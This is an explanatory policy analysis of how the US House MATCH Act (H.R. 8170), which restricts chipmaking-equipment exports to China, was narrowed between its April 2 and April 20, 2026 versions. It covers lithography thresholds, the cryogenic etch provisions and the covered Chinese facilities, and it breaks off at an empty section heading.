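# How the MATCH Act was scaled back before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026

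## What is the MATCH Act, and what happened to it in April 2026?

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is a US House bill, H.R. 8170, that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and press allied countries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to apply the same limits to their own manufacturers. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it on April 2, 2026. On April 16, Reuters reported that he had scaled it back. His full replacement text is dated April 20, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, with one late amendment, by 36 votes to 8. An unrelated education and workforce bill, H.R. 8183, has the same name.

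The narrower text dropped many of the new restrictions in the April 2 bill. It kept a countrywide limit on one class of machine, immersion DUV lithography tools, almost all of which come from the Dutch company ASML.

### The machines and their makers

Factories called fabs build chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer by shining light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Etch tools then cut the pattern into the material underneath, deposition tools lay down new films, and inspection tools measure the result. Making one chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's October 2025 report on a bipartisan investigation into equipment sales to China.

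Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. Dry deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print through air. Immersion DUV machines print through a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows finer features. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China. That leaves immersion DUV as the best lithography a Chinese fab can import. The Select Committee found that Chinese manufacturers can use an older immersion model, ASML's NXT:1980i, to make chips at the 7-nanometre node, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield. (A "node" is the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing; smaller numbers are newer.)

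Five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market. ASML has about 83 percent of lithography, and its competitor in immersion DUV is Japan's Nikon, whose business is much smaller, as Toby Sterling of Reuters noted the day after the bill was introduced. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes etch, deposition, coating and cleaning tools. Its American competitors are Lam Research, which concentrates on etch, deposition and cleaning, and Applied Materials, which sells most kinds of equipment except lithography. KLA, the third American company, makes tools that measure and inspect wafers. Both Lam and Tokyo Electron make cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, mainly for memory chips. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, or 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue.

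The machines need constant attention after delivery, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to carry out preventive maintenance, recalibrate tools and replace parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and staff training as well as on-site repairs. Banning servicing as well as new sales would therefore threaten the machines a fab already owns, in addition to keeping it from expanding.

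### The controls in force in early 2026

The United States acted alone in October 2022 when it imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration then sought support from allies and secured it from the Netherlands and Japan in late January 2023, according to The Diplomat's *The Current State of U.S.-China Chip Competition* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, kept tightening the rules until December 2024. According to ChinaTalk, BIS has not substantively updated them since.

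US export rules for chipmaking equipment have two layers. The first applies to all of China but covers only the three dozen or so types of tool that fabs need solely for advanced chips. "Advanced" means logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory (DRAM) that meets any of several technical thresholds. The second layer covers nearly all US equipment but applies only when the buyer is a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips or a company on the BIS Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Americans also need a licence to service machines already installed at Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.

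Many tools fall between the two layers because fabs need them for both advanced and older chips. The Select Committee calls these tools "node-agnostic". An unlisted Chinese company making older chips can buy them without a licence, and could then divert them to an advanced fab or use them to make more advanced chips than US regulators expect.

The Dutch and Japanese governments run their own export controls. Japan has required licences for 23 categories of equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands restricted three of ASML's newer immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, in late 2023. For the older 1970i and 1980i, the US government required a licence only for machines going to a select group of advanced fabs. The Dutch government has since added a licence requirement for certain immersion tools, but ASML can still ship to parts of the Chinese market (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets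 ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Chinese manufacturers took advantage of the gaps, nearly tripling their orders for the 1980i between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

The three governments' countrywide limits are fairly similar, though they leave some tools that none of the three restricts across China. The governments differ much more over individual factories. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan bans all tool sales to the fabs that Washington has blacklisted. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. Tokyo Electron alone sold such companies $1.23 billion, and ASML $2.98 billion. Not all of those sales would have needed a licence even from an American seller, because the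 Select Committee counted companies on investment and military lists as well as the Entity List. But since 2022, American sales to restricted buyers have fallen while Dutch and Japanese sales to them have risen.

The same split applies to servicing. Van Gerven noted that the Dutch government still allows ASML to repair equipment in China, and ChinaTalk reported that Japan lets Tokyo Electron do the same. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, McGuire (2025) said that advanced Chinese fabs can also get components from allied countries but not from the United States.

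The gap may be somewhat narrower in practice than the written rules suggest. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis written before the committee vote by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits both governments with significant and often discreet steps to keep toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese fabs. Consistent with this, partial figures for early 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to restricted buyers than in 2024, though the Select Committee could not tell whether the drop would last.

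Allied law is a further obstacle. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List but can generally impose some controls beyond those agreed in multilateral regimes. *New Momentum, Old Problems* makes the stronger claim that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral regime for goods with both civilian and military uses. That appears to conflict with the national limits both countries introduced in 2023.

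### Licences, and how US law reaches foreign machines

Whether a licence requirement stops a sale depends on how officials review the application. They refuse it under a policy of denial, and under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review they weigh each application separately and can approve many of them. BIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, but it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for production at the 10-nanometre node and below. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision.

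A countrywide control is a licence rule that applies to a tool going anywhere in the country, apart from stated exemptions. The MATCH Act exempts plants that exist on the day it becomes law, as long as they still belong to a company from outside China and the other "countries of concern", such as Russia and Iran. Both the April 2 bill and the April 20 substitute would therefore spare the plants that South Korean and Taiwanese companies already run in China, but not any new ones. Sterling's early report that the bill would end ASML's sales of older DUV machines to those companies in China was too broad.

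US export controls can apply to a machine built in the Netherlands or Japan in two main ways. Under the de minimis rule, they cover a foreign-made product if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods bound for China. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover foreign-made goods produced with US technology or software, even if no part of them is American. The MATCH Act expands both rules to cover any foreign product with any controlled US content, and any product containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology. The Select Committee pointed out that virtually every complex chipmaking tool contains a chip, so very little equipment would be exempt.

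BIS already has most of this power. In December 2024 it used a foreign direct product rule to control chipmaking tools from some foreign countries, but it exempted 33 others, including the Netherlands and Japan. The administration could immediately claim jurisdiction over far more of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales by withdrawing the exemption. McGuire urged it to do so until the allies adopt matching rules. The MATCH Act would take that decision away from the administration.

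### The April 2 bill and its sponsors

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets deadlines for federal agencies. Within 60 days of enactment, the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments, would have to list the equipment and factories that warrant control. Talks with allied governments would begin immediately, and Congress would receive a briefing on them by day 90.

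By day 150, the officials would have to bring US-made equipment fully under the new controls. They would also have to certify by then that every allied supplier country had put matching controls in place, or else name the countries that had not. The United States would extend its own controls to equipment shipped from the named countries, ban those countries' sales to the listed factories, and require US licences for servicing there. A single waiver could postpone the deadline by up to 90 days, and the act would expire after five years.

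The launch press release, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026), presents the deadline as leverage for American negotiators. The bill's supporters had two complaints about the existing rules. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, argued that Beijing easily evades restrictions on named companies by using front companies, and that American toolmakers lose out because they face stricter rules than their allied competitors. The April 2 bill sought to address the first complaint with countrywide controls and the second by bringing allies' rules into line with American ones.

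Baumgartner's bill had ten original cosponsors, five from each party. The Republicans included John Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga, both of Michigan. Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee, whose report had already recommended a countrywide limit on the older immersion machines, and Huizenga chairs the subcommittee that oversees export controls. The Democrats were John Mannion and Josh Riley of New York, Jared Golden of Maine, Maggie Goodlander of New Hampshire and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

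Presidents, not Congress, had led the earlier rounds of restrictions. Karen Freifeld of Reuters linked the shift to Congress to the Trump administration, which had held back updates to the controls and loosened curbs on advanced chips.

Ricketts introduced the companion bill, S. 4281, on April 13 with Democrats Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer of New York and Republican Jim Risch of Idaho. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) closely follows the April 2 bill, with the same 150-day deadline and policy of denial. But it emphasizes persuasion more, describing a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives for allies as the best and most sustainable route to alignment.

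### From the Reuters report to the committee vote

Three days later Freifeld reported that Baumgartner was preparing a narrower version. It dropped many of the early April restrictions, including the countrywide curbs on cryogenic etch tools, but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV. Foreign companies would still be barred from selling to SMIC or to the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC for any facility that Washington bars from using American tools. Servicing at covered factories would still need a licence, but applications would no longer face a policy of denial. The original version, which one expert described to Reuters as a "runaway train", had alarmed equipment makers in the United States and abroad.

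Freifeld worked from a draft that outsiders could not check. Tom's Hardware said in *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* that the draft did not seem to be on any official website. The text the committee posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is stamped 8:58 a.m. on April 20, four days after the Reuters story. The story is therefore good evidence of the rewrite's direction but weaker evidence of its wording, which matters because a single threshold or classification number in export control law can decide whether a machine may ship.

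An amendment in the nature of a substitute replaces the entire text of a bill. Baumgartner's strikes everything after the enacting clause, the standard formula at the start of every act of Congress, and inserts new text. The bill keeps its number, name and list of cosponsors, so the two versions are easy to confuse.

The committee considered the substitute at a markup, where members debate a bill, vote on amendments and decide whether to send it to the full House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 22 measures for that day, most of them on export controls. Members used Baumgartner's substitute as the base text, so any further amendment would change the substitute rather than the April 2 bill. They adopted one more amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote and then approved the amended text.

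From that day, the House and Senate had noticeably different bills with the same name. The Senate bill, S. 4281, still named cryogenic etch tools and required officials to refuse licences outright. ChinaTalk later described the two versions as identical in substance, which is close to true of the April 2 bill but not of the text the House committee approved.

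## Which machines did the revision drop, and how did it keep the limit on immersion DUV?

The April 2 bill listed four groups of tools to be controlled across China, including every immersion DUV scanner and every cryogenic etcher. Baumgartner's April 20 substitute deleted that list and names no type of machine. It still covers immersion scanners because it borrows part of an existing entry in the US export rules, leaving out one of that entry's technical limits. A different entry covers most cobalt deposition tools and the better through-silicon-via etchers. Cryogenic etchers and a wide range of inspection, cleaning and deposition equipment are no longer guaranteed to be covered.

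### The two definitions, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives bill of April 2 and the substitute of April 20 both begin with a general test. Equipment or a component qualifies if US law can apply to it and if officials determine that no country of concern makes an equivalent in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. Each text then adds a minimum list of items that count regardless of the test. The bill calls everything that qualifies "covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment", while the substitute calls it "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment".

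| Part of the definition | April 2 bill | April 20 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Comparison with Chinese and other tools at the date of enactment | Same comparison, with no date |
| Items already under licence | Equipment, materials and software that need a licence for a country of concern | Equipment, software, subsystems, parts and components, where a US or allied licence rule carries a presumption of denial |
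| Named tools | Immersion DUV, through-silicon-via deposition and etch, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition | None |
| 3B001 and 3B002 | Presumed in, but officials may exempt items | Always in |
| 3B993 | Presumed in, but officials may exempt items | Only item f.1, without its overlay limit; always in |
| Version of the codes | In force at enactment | In force on January 1, 2026 |

The codes are Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), which US rules use to list controlled items. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of those rules, 3B001 is the main entry for chipmaking equipment. 3B002 covers test and inspection tools, mostly for microwave chips and the patterned plates that EUV machines use. 3B993, which BIS created in December 2024, covers a second tier of tools, many with looser thresholds than their counterparts in 3B001.

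The substitute makes little practical difference to 3B001 and 3B002, although officials can no longer exempt anything in them. Every item in the two entries already needs a licence for China, and the April 2 bill's clause on licensed items covered them with no exemptions. The power to exempt mattered mainly for 3B993, where US licence rules depend on the buyer.

In both versions, the clause on licensed items applies to items that need a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". Read literally, it could include a tool that needs a licence only for North Korea, also a country of concern, and so cover almost all chipmaking equipment. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that, because the clause on ECCNs would then add nothing. It makes more sense to read the clause as covering items whose licence requirement applies to a whole country, as some US rules do for all of China.

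The substitute also removed "materials" from this clause. The April 2 bill would have covered licensed chipmaking materials, such as some of the light-sensitive resists in ECCN 3C002. The substitute covers materials only through the separate restrictions on particular factories.

### How the substitute reaches every immersion scanner

The key words in the substitute are in a parenthesis. It covers equipment that meets the parameters of 3B993.f.1, "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2". To see what that does, it helps to set out what f.1 requires. The item covers machines that project a pattern onto a wafer one section at a time, and such a machine must meet three conditions:

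1. Its light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer.
2. Its "minimum resolvable feature size" is 45 nanometres or less.
3. Its "dedicated chuck overlay" is greater than 1.50 nanometres and no greater than 2.40.

Overlay is a machine's error in aligning one printed layer with another, so a lower figure is better. "Dedicated chuck" means that the same machine prints both layers. Overlay matters a great deal to Chinese fabs because, without EUV, they have to build fine patterns in many separate steps. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps without EUV, compared with nine with it.

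The third condition is the whole of f.1.b.2. Leaving it out removes both the upper and lower overlay limits but keeps the conditions on wavelength and feature size. The substitute uses the wording in force on January 1, 2026. The three conditions are the same in the rule that created the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and in the August 2026 edition of the list, so they almost certainly applied in that form on January 1, 2026.

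The clause has an effect only if the parenthesis is read as deleting the overlay condition. A toolmaker's lawyer might argue that the parenthesis instead excludes machines whose overlay falls inside the window, but f.1 covers only those machines, so the clause would then cover nothing.

The two remaining conditions never mention water or immersion, yet they separate immersion machines from dry ones. The regulation calculates the minimum feature size with a version of the standard formula for optical resolution, which ASML also uses in its product roadmaps:

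minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can bring to the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives a dry machine using 193-nanometre light at least 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1, or about 48 nanometres, which is too high to meet the 45-nanometre cut-off. Water between the lens and the wafer allows a higher aperture. ASML's immersion machines reach 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. An immersion machine would fall outside the limit only if its aperture were below about 1.07. EUV machines use a shorter wavelength and so fall outside f.1, but 3B001 already covers them.

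The rules already restrict ASML's NXT:2000i scanner. It has an overlay error of 1.4 nanometres, according to Raaijmakers (2021), and an aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* product page. With that aperture and 193-nanometre light, its minimum feature size is about 36 nanometres. 3B001, the entry with countrywide licence rules, has the same conditions on wavelength and feature size as 3B993.f.1, but its overlay limit is 1.50 nanometres or less. The NXT:2000i meets these conditions, so it belongs in 3B001. So does the later NXT:2100i, which has an overlay error of 0.9 nanometres, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page. Both versions of the bill cover these machines.

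ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* page gives the same wavelength and aperture for this older scanner, and therefore the same minimum feature size. Its overlay is 2.5 nanometres or less. If 2.5 is taken as the machine's rating, it is too imprecise for 3B001 and just above the 2.40-nanometre ceiling in 3B993. It would fall into 3B991, a broad entry for less advanced equipment that carries only anti-terrorism controls and has no general licence requirement for China. The substitute removes the overlay condition, and the machine meets the two that remain, so the countrywide control applies.

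The NXT:1965Ci also shows why the drafters might have distrusted an overlay limit. ASML describes it as a machine for volume production at "sub 20 nm nodes", using several exposures per layer, and the US definition of advanced logic chips begins at 16/14 nanometres. A scanner can therefore fall outside both overlay thresholds and still be of some use for making chips near the level the rules are meant to restrict. Tom's Hardware reported that the Dutch controls cover the NXT:1970i and newer models, so they may not cover the NXT:1965Ci either.

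Few new sales depend on this model, however. The oldest immersion scanner on ASML's *DUV lithography systems* page is the NXT:1980Fi. Dropping the overlay ceiling probably matters most for second-hand machines like the NXT:1965Ci or the older NXT:1950i, which had an overlay error of 3 nanometres. It also closes a loophole, because under the ceiling a manufacturer could exempt a scanner from the controls by rating its overlay slightly above 2.40 nanometres.

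The commercially important machine is the NXT:1980i, the model that Chinese fabs rushed to order in 2024. One version has an overlay of 1.6 nanometres or less, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page. That falls within the 3B993 range, so the substitute would have covered it even if it had kept the overlay condition. Including 3B993.f.1 at all was the decisive step for this series, because it extends a restriction on certain buyers to the whole country.

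### The other named tools

The April 2 bill covered its named tools "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Without that phrase, a tool is guaranteed coverage only if it meets the technical thresholds in 3B001.

Cobalt deposition tools lose the least coverage, because 3B001 covers equipment that plates cobalt onto a wafer, tools that fill gaps with it by chemical vapour deposition, and several systems that deposit it as one step in a sequence. Chipmakers use cobalt in some of the finest wiring and contacts on a chip. A basic machine that only sputters cobalt would not match any of those descriptions.

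Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a chip, and manufacturers use them to stack memory chips. 3B001 covers an etcher for these connections if it removes silicon faster than 7 microns a minute, keeps depth variation across the wafer to 2 percent or less, and cuts holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. It also covers certain tools that expose the finished connections. The revision drops slower or less even etchers. It also drops deposition tools for through-silicon vias as a category, since neither 3B001 nor 3B993 has an item for them, though some may qualify under other descriptions.

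The largest loss in number of tool types comes from the remainder of 3B993. That entry includes:

- inspection tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and instruments that measure overlay very precisely;
- etchers for deep, narrow holes;
- deposition tools for certain carbon and silicon-carbon films;
- equipment for plasma doping, very brief high-temperature heating and some kinds of cleaning;
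- add-ons that raise the output of the listed DUV scanners by more than 1 percent.

The April 2 bill would have presumed that all of this equipment needed countrywide control, and officials would have had to justify any exemption. The substitute reverses that presumption, so an inspection tool from KLA, for example, comes under countrywide control only if officials find that it meets the general test or if it falls under the clause on licensed items.

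The list could still be broad. The substitute requires officials to identify all equipment that passes the general test, so they would have to include a cryogenic etcher if they concluded that no country of concern makes a comparable one in volume. The substitute removed Congress's own decision that these tools qualify.

### Was dropping cryogenic etch cosmetic?

Tom's Hardware called the removal of the cryogenic etch provision "somewhat cosmetic", saying that existing export controls already kept these tools from Chinese chipmakers. That is partly right about American tools, but overstated.

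The items in 3B001 and 3B993 define etchers by the holes they can cut and the hardware they contain, not by whether they run at low temperature. 3B993 covers tools that etch holes in insulating material more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, with an opening under 100 nanometres, if the tool also has a pulsed power source and fast gas valves. If the opening is under 40 nanometres, the tool is covered even without that hardware. Cryogenic etchers for memory chips etch holes like these, so 3B993 probably covers many of them.

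In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set licence requirements for 3B993 that depend on the buyer. They apply to a group of Entity List companies that BIS linked to advanced chipmaking, and separate rules cover fabs that make advanced chips. This leaves a gap for unlisted companies that make older chips. Tom's Hardware acknowledged the gap later in its article, noting that Chinese chipmakers might obtain such tools for their outdated fabs. The article also said that cryogenic etchers had been covered since 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls.

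Some cryogenic etchers may fall under a stricter rule, 3B001, which covers directional dry etchers with a pulsed power source, valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones. Exporting such a tool to any buyer in China, or to most other countries, requires a licence. If the leading cryogenic models have all three features, the substitute still covers them through 3B001, and Tom's Hardware is right about those models.

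The December 2024 rule exempts exports from Japan, so Tokyo Electron's sales depend on which tools Japan requires a license to export and how the Japanese government handles applications. Tom's Hardware offered no evidence on either point. Tokyo Electron's large sales to restricted Chinese companies suggest that Japanese controls let a good deal of equipment through, but the sales totals do not list etchers separately.

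The deletion therefore matters legally, above all for Tokyo Electron, but its immediate effect on China's chip output is probably smaller. Fabs need cryogenic etching mainly for flash memory with many layers, and the companies that make such memory would still face the substitute's restrictions on particular factories. The remaining risk is that they could get the machines through an unlisted company.

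### Parts, allied licences and the component review

In some respects the substitute goes further than the April 2 bill. Its clause on licensed items adds subsystems, parts and components that "enable production of or are incorporated into" equipment. The addition fits a concern stated in both versions, that Chinese toolmakers rely on American and allied components to build their own machines.

The addition's grammar allows two readings. The addition may cover a part only if the part itself already needs a licence, or it may cover any part that goes into a machine that needs one, which could include ordinary pumps and valves with many other uses. Officials would have to choose between these readings when they write the regulations.

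The substitute covers "equipment or components" under 3B001 and 3B002, but only "equipment" under 3B993.f.1, which includes older immersion scanners. A complete NXT:1980i would therefore come under countrywide control automatically, but a spare part made for it might not, unless officials added the part under the general test. Parts delivered to the factories that the bill targets would still face separate restrictions.

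The same clause now refers expressly to licences from allied supplier countries. If the Netherlands or Japan applies a presumption of denial to a tool, meaning that it normally refuses to license it for China, that tool automatically joins the American list, even if US rules do not yet restrict it throughout China. Tools for which Japan requires a licence but reviews applications case by case would therefore stay out of this part of the definition.

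The substitute also tells officials which components to examine in their first review, due 90 days after enactment. The examples are:

- electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with electric charge and, in advanced etchers, control its temperature zone by zone;
- deep ultraviolet light sources, as well as certain optics and lasers;
- certain radio-frequency power generators, which supply the energy for the plasma in etch and deposition tools, and the impedance matching networks that deliver that energy efficiently.

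This provision requires a review but does not itself impose a control. Officials must assess "what, if any" equipment and components qualify, so they could decide that none of the examples do. The drafters tried to make that difficult by requiring officials who leave out a listed item to explain their method to Congress and certify that the government has no information suggesting that the item qualifies. But a numbering error weakens this requirement. It refers to items listed in subsection (b)(1), which lists none. The chucks and light sources are in (b)(2). The intention is clear enough, but an agency that wanted to avoid the certification could point to the mistake.

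### A comparison without a date

The April 2 bill fixed the comparison with Chinese tools at the date of enactment. If no country of concern made a comparable deposition tool in volume on that day, later Chinese progress would not take the tool off the list. Likewise, the general test would not cover a tool that Chinese companies could already match on that day, even if the market leader's version later became far better.

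Under the substitute, officials repeat the comparison in each annual review. If a Chinese company began mass-producing a comparable deposition tool two years after enactment, officials could conclude that the American and allied versions no longer passed the test. Companies could then sell those versions again to buyers that the factory restrictions do not cover. If the market leader instead released a much better model, officials could add a previously unlisted tool to the list.

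The change is defensible, because once Chinese fabs can buy an equivalent at home, a ban costs foreign toolmakers sales while denying China little. But the outcome now depends on two terms that the substitute leaves undefined, "in high volume" and "comparable". The substitute asks officials to work out how they will make the determination and lets companies submit information confidentially. A toolmaker that wants to resume sales would have good reason to submit evidence that its Chinese rivals have caught up, and outsiders would find that evidence hard to check.

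Immersion DUV scanners are on the minimum list, which applies whatever the comparison shows, so the countrywide limit on them would remain even if a Chinese company began mass-producing a scanner as good as ASML's.

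## Which Chinese companies and factories stayed covered?

Both versions of the bill limit certain tools countrywide and restrict certain factories much more heavily. Those factories would lose access to almost everything that US law can control, including ordinary etchers and spare parts that other Chinese buyers could still import. The April 2 bill would have applied these heavier restrictions to every plant connected with five Chinese chip companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and Huawei, the telecoms group that also designs chips.

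The April 20 substitute names no company, but it covers plants in China that make advanced-node chips, the facilities of Chinese toolmakers, and the SMIC, CXMT and YMTC plants that were already under US restrictions at the start of 2026. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether those three companies' other plants are covered. Huawei and Hua Hong plants are now covered only if they make advanced-node chips or individually qualify in some other way.

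### The April 2 bill's "covered facility"

In the U.S. House of Representatives bill of April 2, a plant could become a covered facility because of what it made or because of whom it was connected to. Any plant in China or another country of concern counted if it made advanced-node chips, apart from existing plants that still belonged to foreign companies. A plant also counted, whatever it made, if it "is or ever has been" owned or controlled by any of the following, shared an owner with them, or manufactured at their direction:

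- SMIC, CXMT or YMTC;
- Huawei or Hua Hong;
- any producer, manufacturer or developer of chipmaking equipment based in a country of concern;
- any subsidiary, affiliate or successor of these companies, or any organisation that had a joint venture, research agreement, technology-transfer agreement or similar arrangement with them.

The words "ever has been" meant that SMIC could not free a plant from the restrictions by selling it to a friendly new owner. A plant would also have stayed on the list after a genuine sale to a foreign buyer.

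The partnership clause was far broader than its sponsors could have wanted. It covered all of a partner's facilities, including those with no part in the joint project, and had no geographical limit or exemption for foreign-owned plants. Under a literal reading, a European chipmaker that signed a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker would have turned its own European plants into covered facilities. Western chipmakers do deal with Chinese toolmakers. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports that a chipmaker with US operations had bought machines from ACM Research, which the committee describes as a Chinese producer, and had formally certified them for its production line. Many companies would have had to work out whether such dealings counted as a "collaboration agreement" under the clause.

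The clause also cited the wrong paragraph. It applied to partners of the companies described in "paragraph (10)(B)", but paragraph 10 only defines terms such as "export". The drafters clearly meant paragraph 8. A court might have read it that way, but the clause still needed rewriting.

### What the substitute put in its place

The U.S. House of Representatives substitute of April 20 uses a new term, "key semiconductor manufacturing facility", and a much shorter definition.

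| Group | April 2 bill | April 20 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Plants making advanced-node chips in a country of concern | In, except existing foreign-owned plants | Same |
| SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | All plants, past and present | Plants under US end-user or end-use restrictions on January 1, 2026, and possibly all current plants |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | All plants, past and present | No special mention |
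| Chinese toolmakers | Producers, manufacturers and developers | Producers and manufacturers |
| Subsidiaries and affiliates | Those of every company above | Those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, subject to the same condition as their parents |
| Joint-venture and research partners | In | No special mention |

The substitute still covers all of Chinese toolmakers' facilities, regardless of what their machines are for. The only change for these companies is that it drops the word "developer". This could matter in lithography, where the Select Committee found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. A start-up with only a prototype scanner could argue that it develops equipment but does not yet produce any, though established toolmakers could not.

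The substitute also defines "advanced-node" as the US export rules did on January 1, 2026, whereas the April 2 bill gave no date. A later administration therefore could not add plants to the list or remove them by changing the thresholds in those rules.

### The two cross-references

Both versions identify SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing section 5949(j)(3) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. That section concerns government purchasing, not exports. Mayer Brown's *The US Fiscal Year 2023 NDAA Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products* (2022) explains that section 5949 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese chips, starting five years after enactment. It applies to chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, "or any subsidiary, affiliate, or successor" of those companies.

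The substitute's definition therefore still covers affiliates of these three companies, even though its own text no longer has an affiliate clause. Neither version defines "affiliate", so a joint venture in which SMIC holds a minority stake may or may not be covered. Section 5949 also lets the defence and commerce secretaries add products from other companies connected to a foreign country of concern. But the MATCH Act cites only subparagraphs (A) and (B), which ChinaTalk reads as meaning SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, so officials could not use Section 5949 to bring Huawei or Hua Hong back in.

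Under the substitute, the three companies' facilities count only if US "end-user" or "end-use" controls already applied on January 1, 2026, a condition the April 2 bill did not have. End-user controls depend on who the buyer is, and the Entity List is the main example. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item, such as making advanced chips. As an example of controls that count, the substitute cites the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (90 Fed. Reg. 5298, 2025).

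Most of that rule deals with how contract chipmakers should check that customers are not secretly ordering restricted AI chips. The drafters cited it because of two amendments near the end.

BIS widened its definition of advanced DRAM in January 2025. In 2022 it had set the limit at a "half-pitch" of 18 nanometres, a measure of how closely a chip's repeated lines are spaced. In December 2024 it converted that limit into figures from an industry roadmap, covering chips with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. But real chips of that generation have larger cells and lower density than the theoretical chip in the roadmap, so some plants fell outside the controls. The January 2025 change raised the cell-size limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added any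 DRAM chip with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. BIS wrote that the change would cover DRAM plants the previous definition had missed.

The other amendment concerned foreign-made equipment. BIS had written rules extending US jurisdiction over foreign goods sold to 16 companies on the Entity List. The amendment applied those rules to goods sold to any facility making advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not its owner was on the list, if the seller knew where the goods were going.

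These amendments matter most for CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* gives Entity List dates for Huawei (2019), SMIC (2020) and YMTC (2022), but none for CXMT. If the substitute had relied on the Entity List alone, CXMT's plants might have fallen outside this part of the definition. Because the substitute cites the 2025 rule, restrictions on a memory plant's activity clearly count too.

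### Does "restricted" describe the plant or the company?

The substitute covers any facility "of any entity" on the section 5949 list "that is restricted" by US controls. The phrase "that is restricted" could describe either the company or the facility. If it describes the company, all of SMIC's plants are covered because SMIC is on the Entity List. Otherwise, a plant is covered only if it is restricted itself.

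The grammar slightly favours applying the test to the company rather than to each plant, since "entity" is the nearer noun. The reference to the 2025 rule also supports that reading. The rule's end-use controls apply to plants that make advanced chips, which the substitute already covers separately, so citing the rule would add little if the test applied plant by plant.

But if a restriction on the parent company were enough, the condition would exclude none of SMIC's or YMTC's own plants and would do little more than screen out some affiliates. That is hard to reconcile with a rewrite meant to narrow the bill. Freifeld, who had seen the April 16 draft, understood the limit to apply to individual facilities that Washington bars from using American tools. That description leaves unclear whether a plant counts if it needs a licence but often gets one, as SMIC's did for years, because a licence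 requirement is a restriction but not a bar. BIS and the State Department would have to settle this in their first review, when they must determine which companies, subsidiaries and affiliates qualify.

### The names that disappeared

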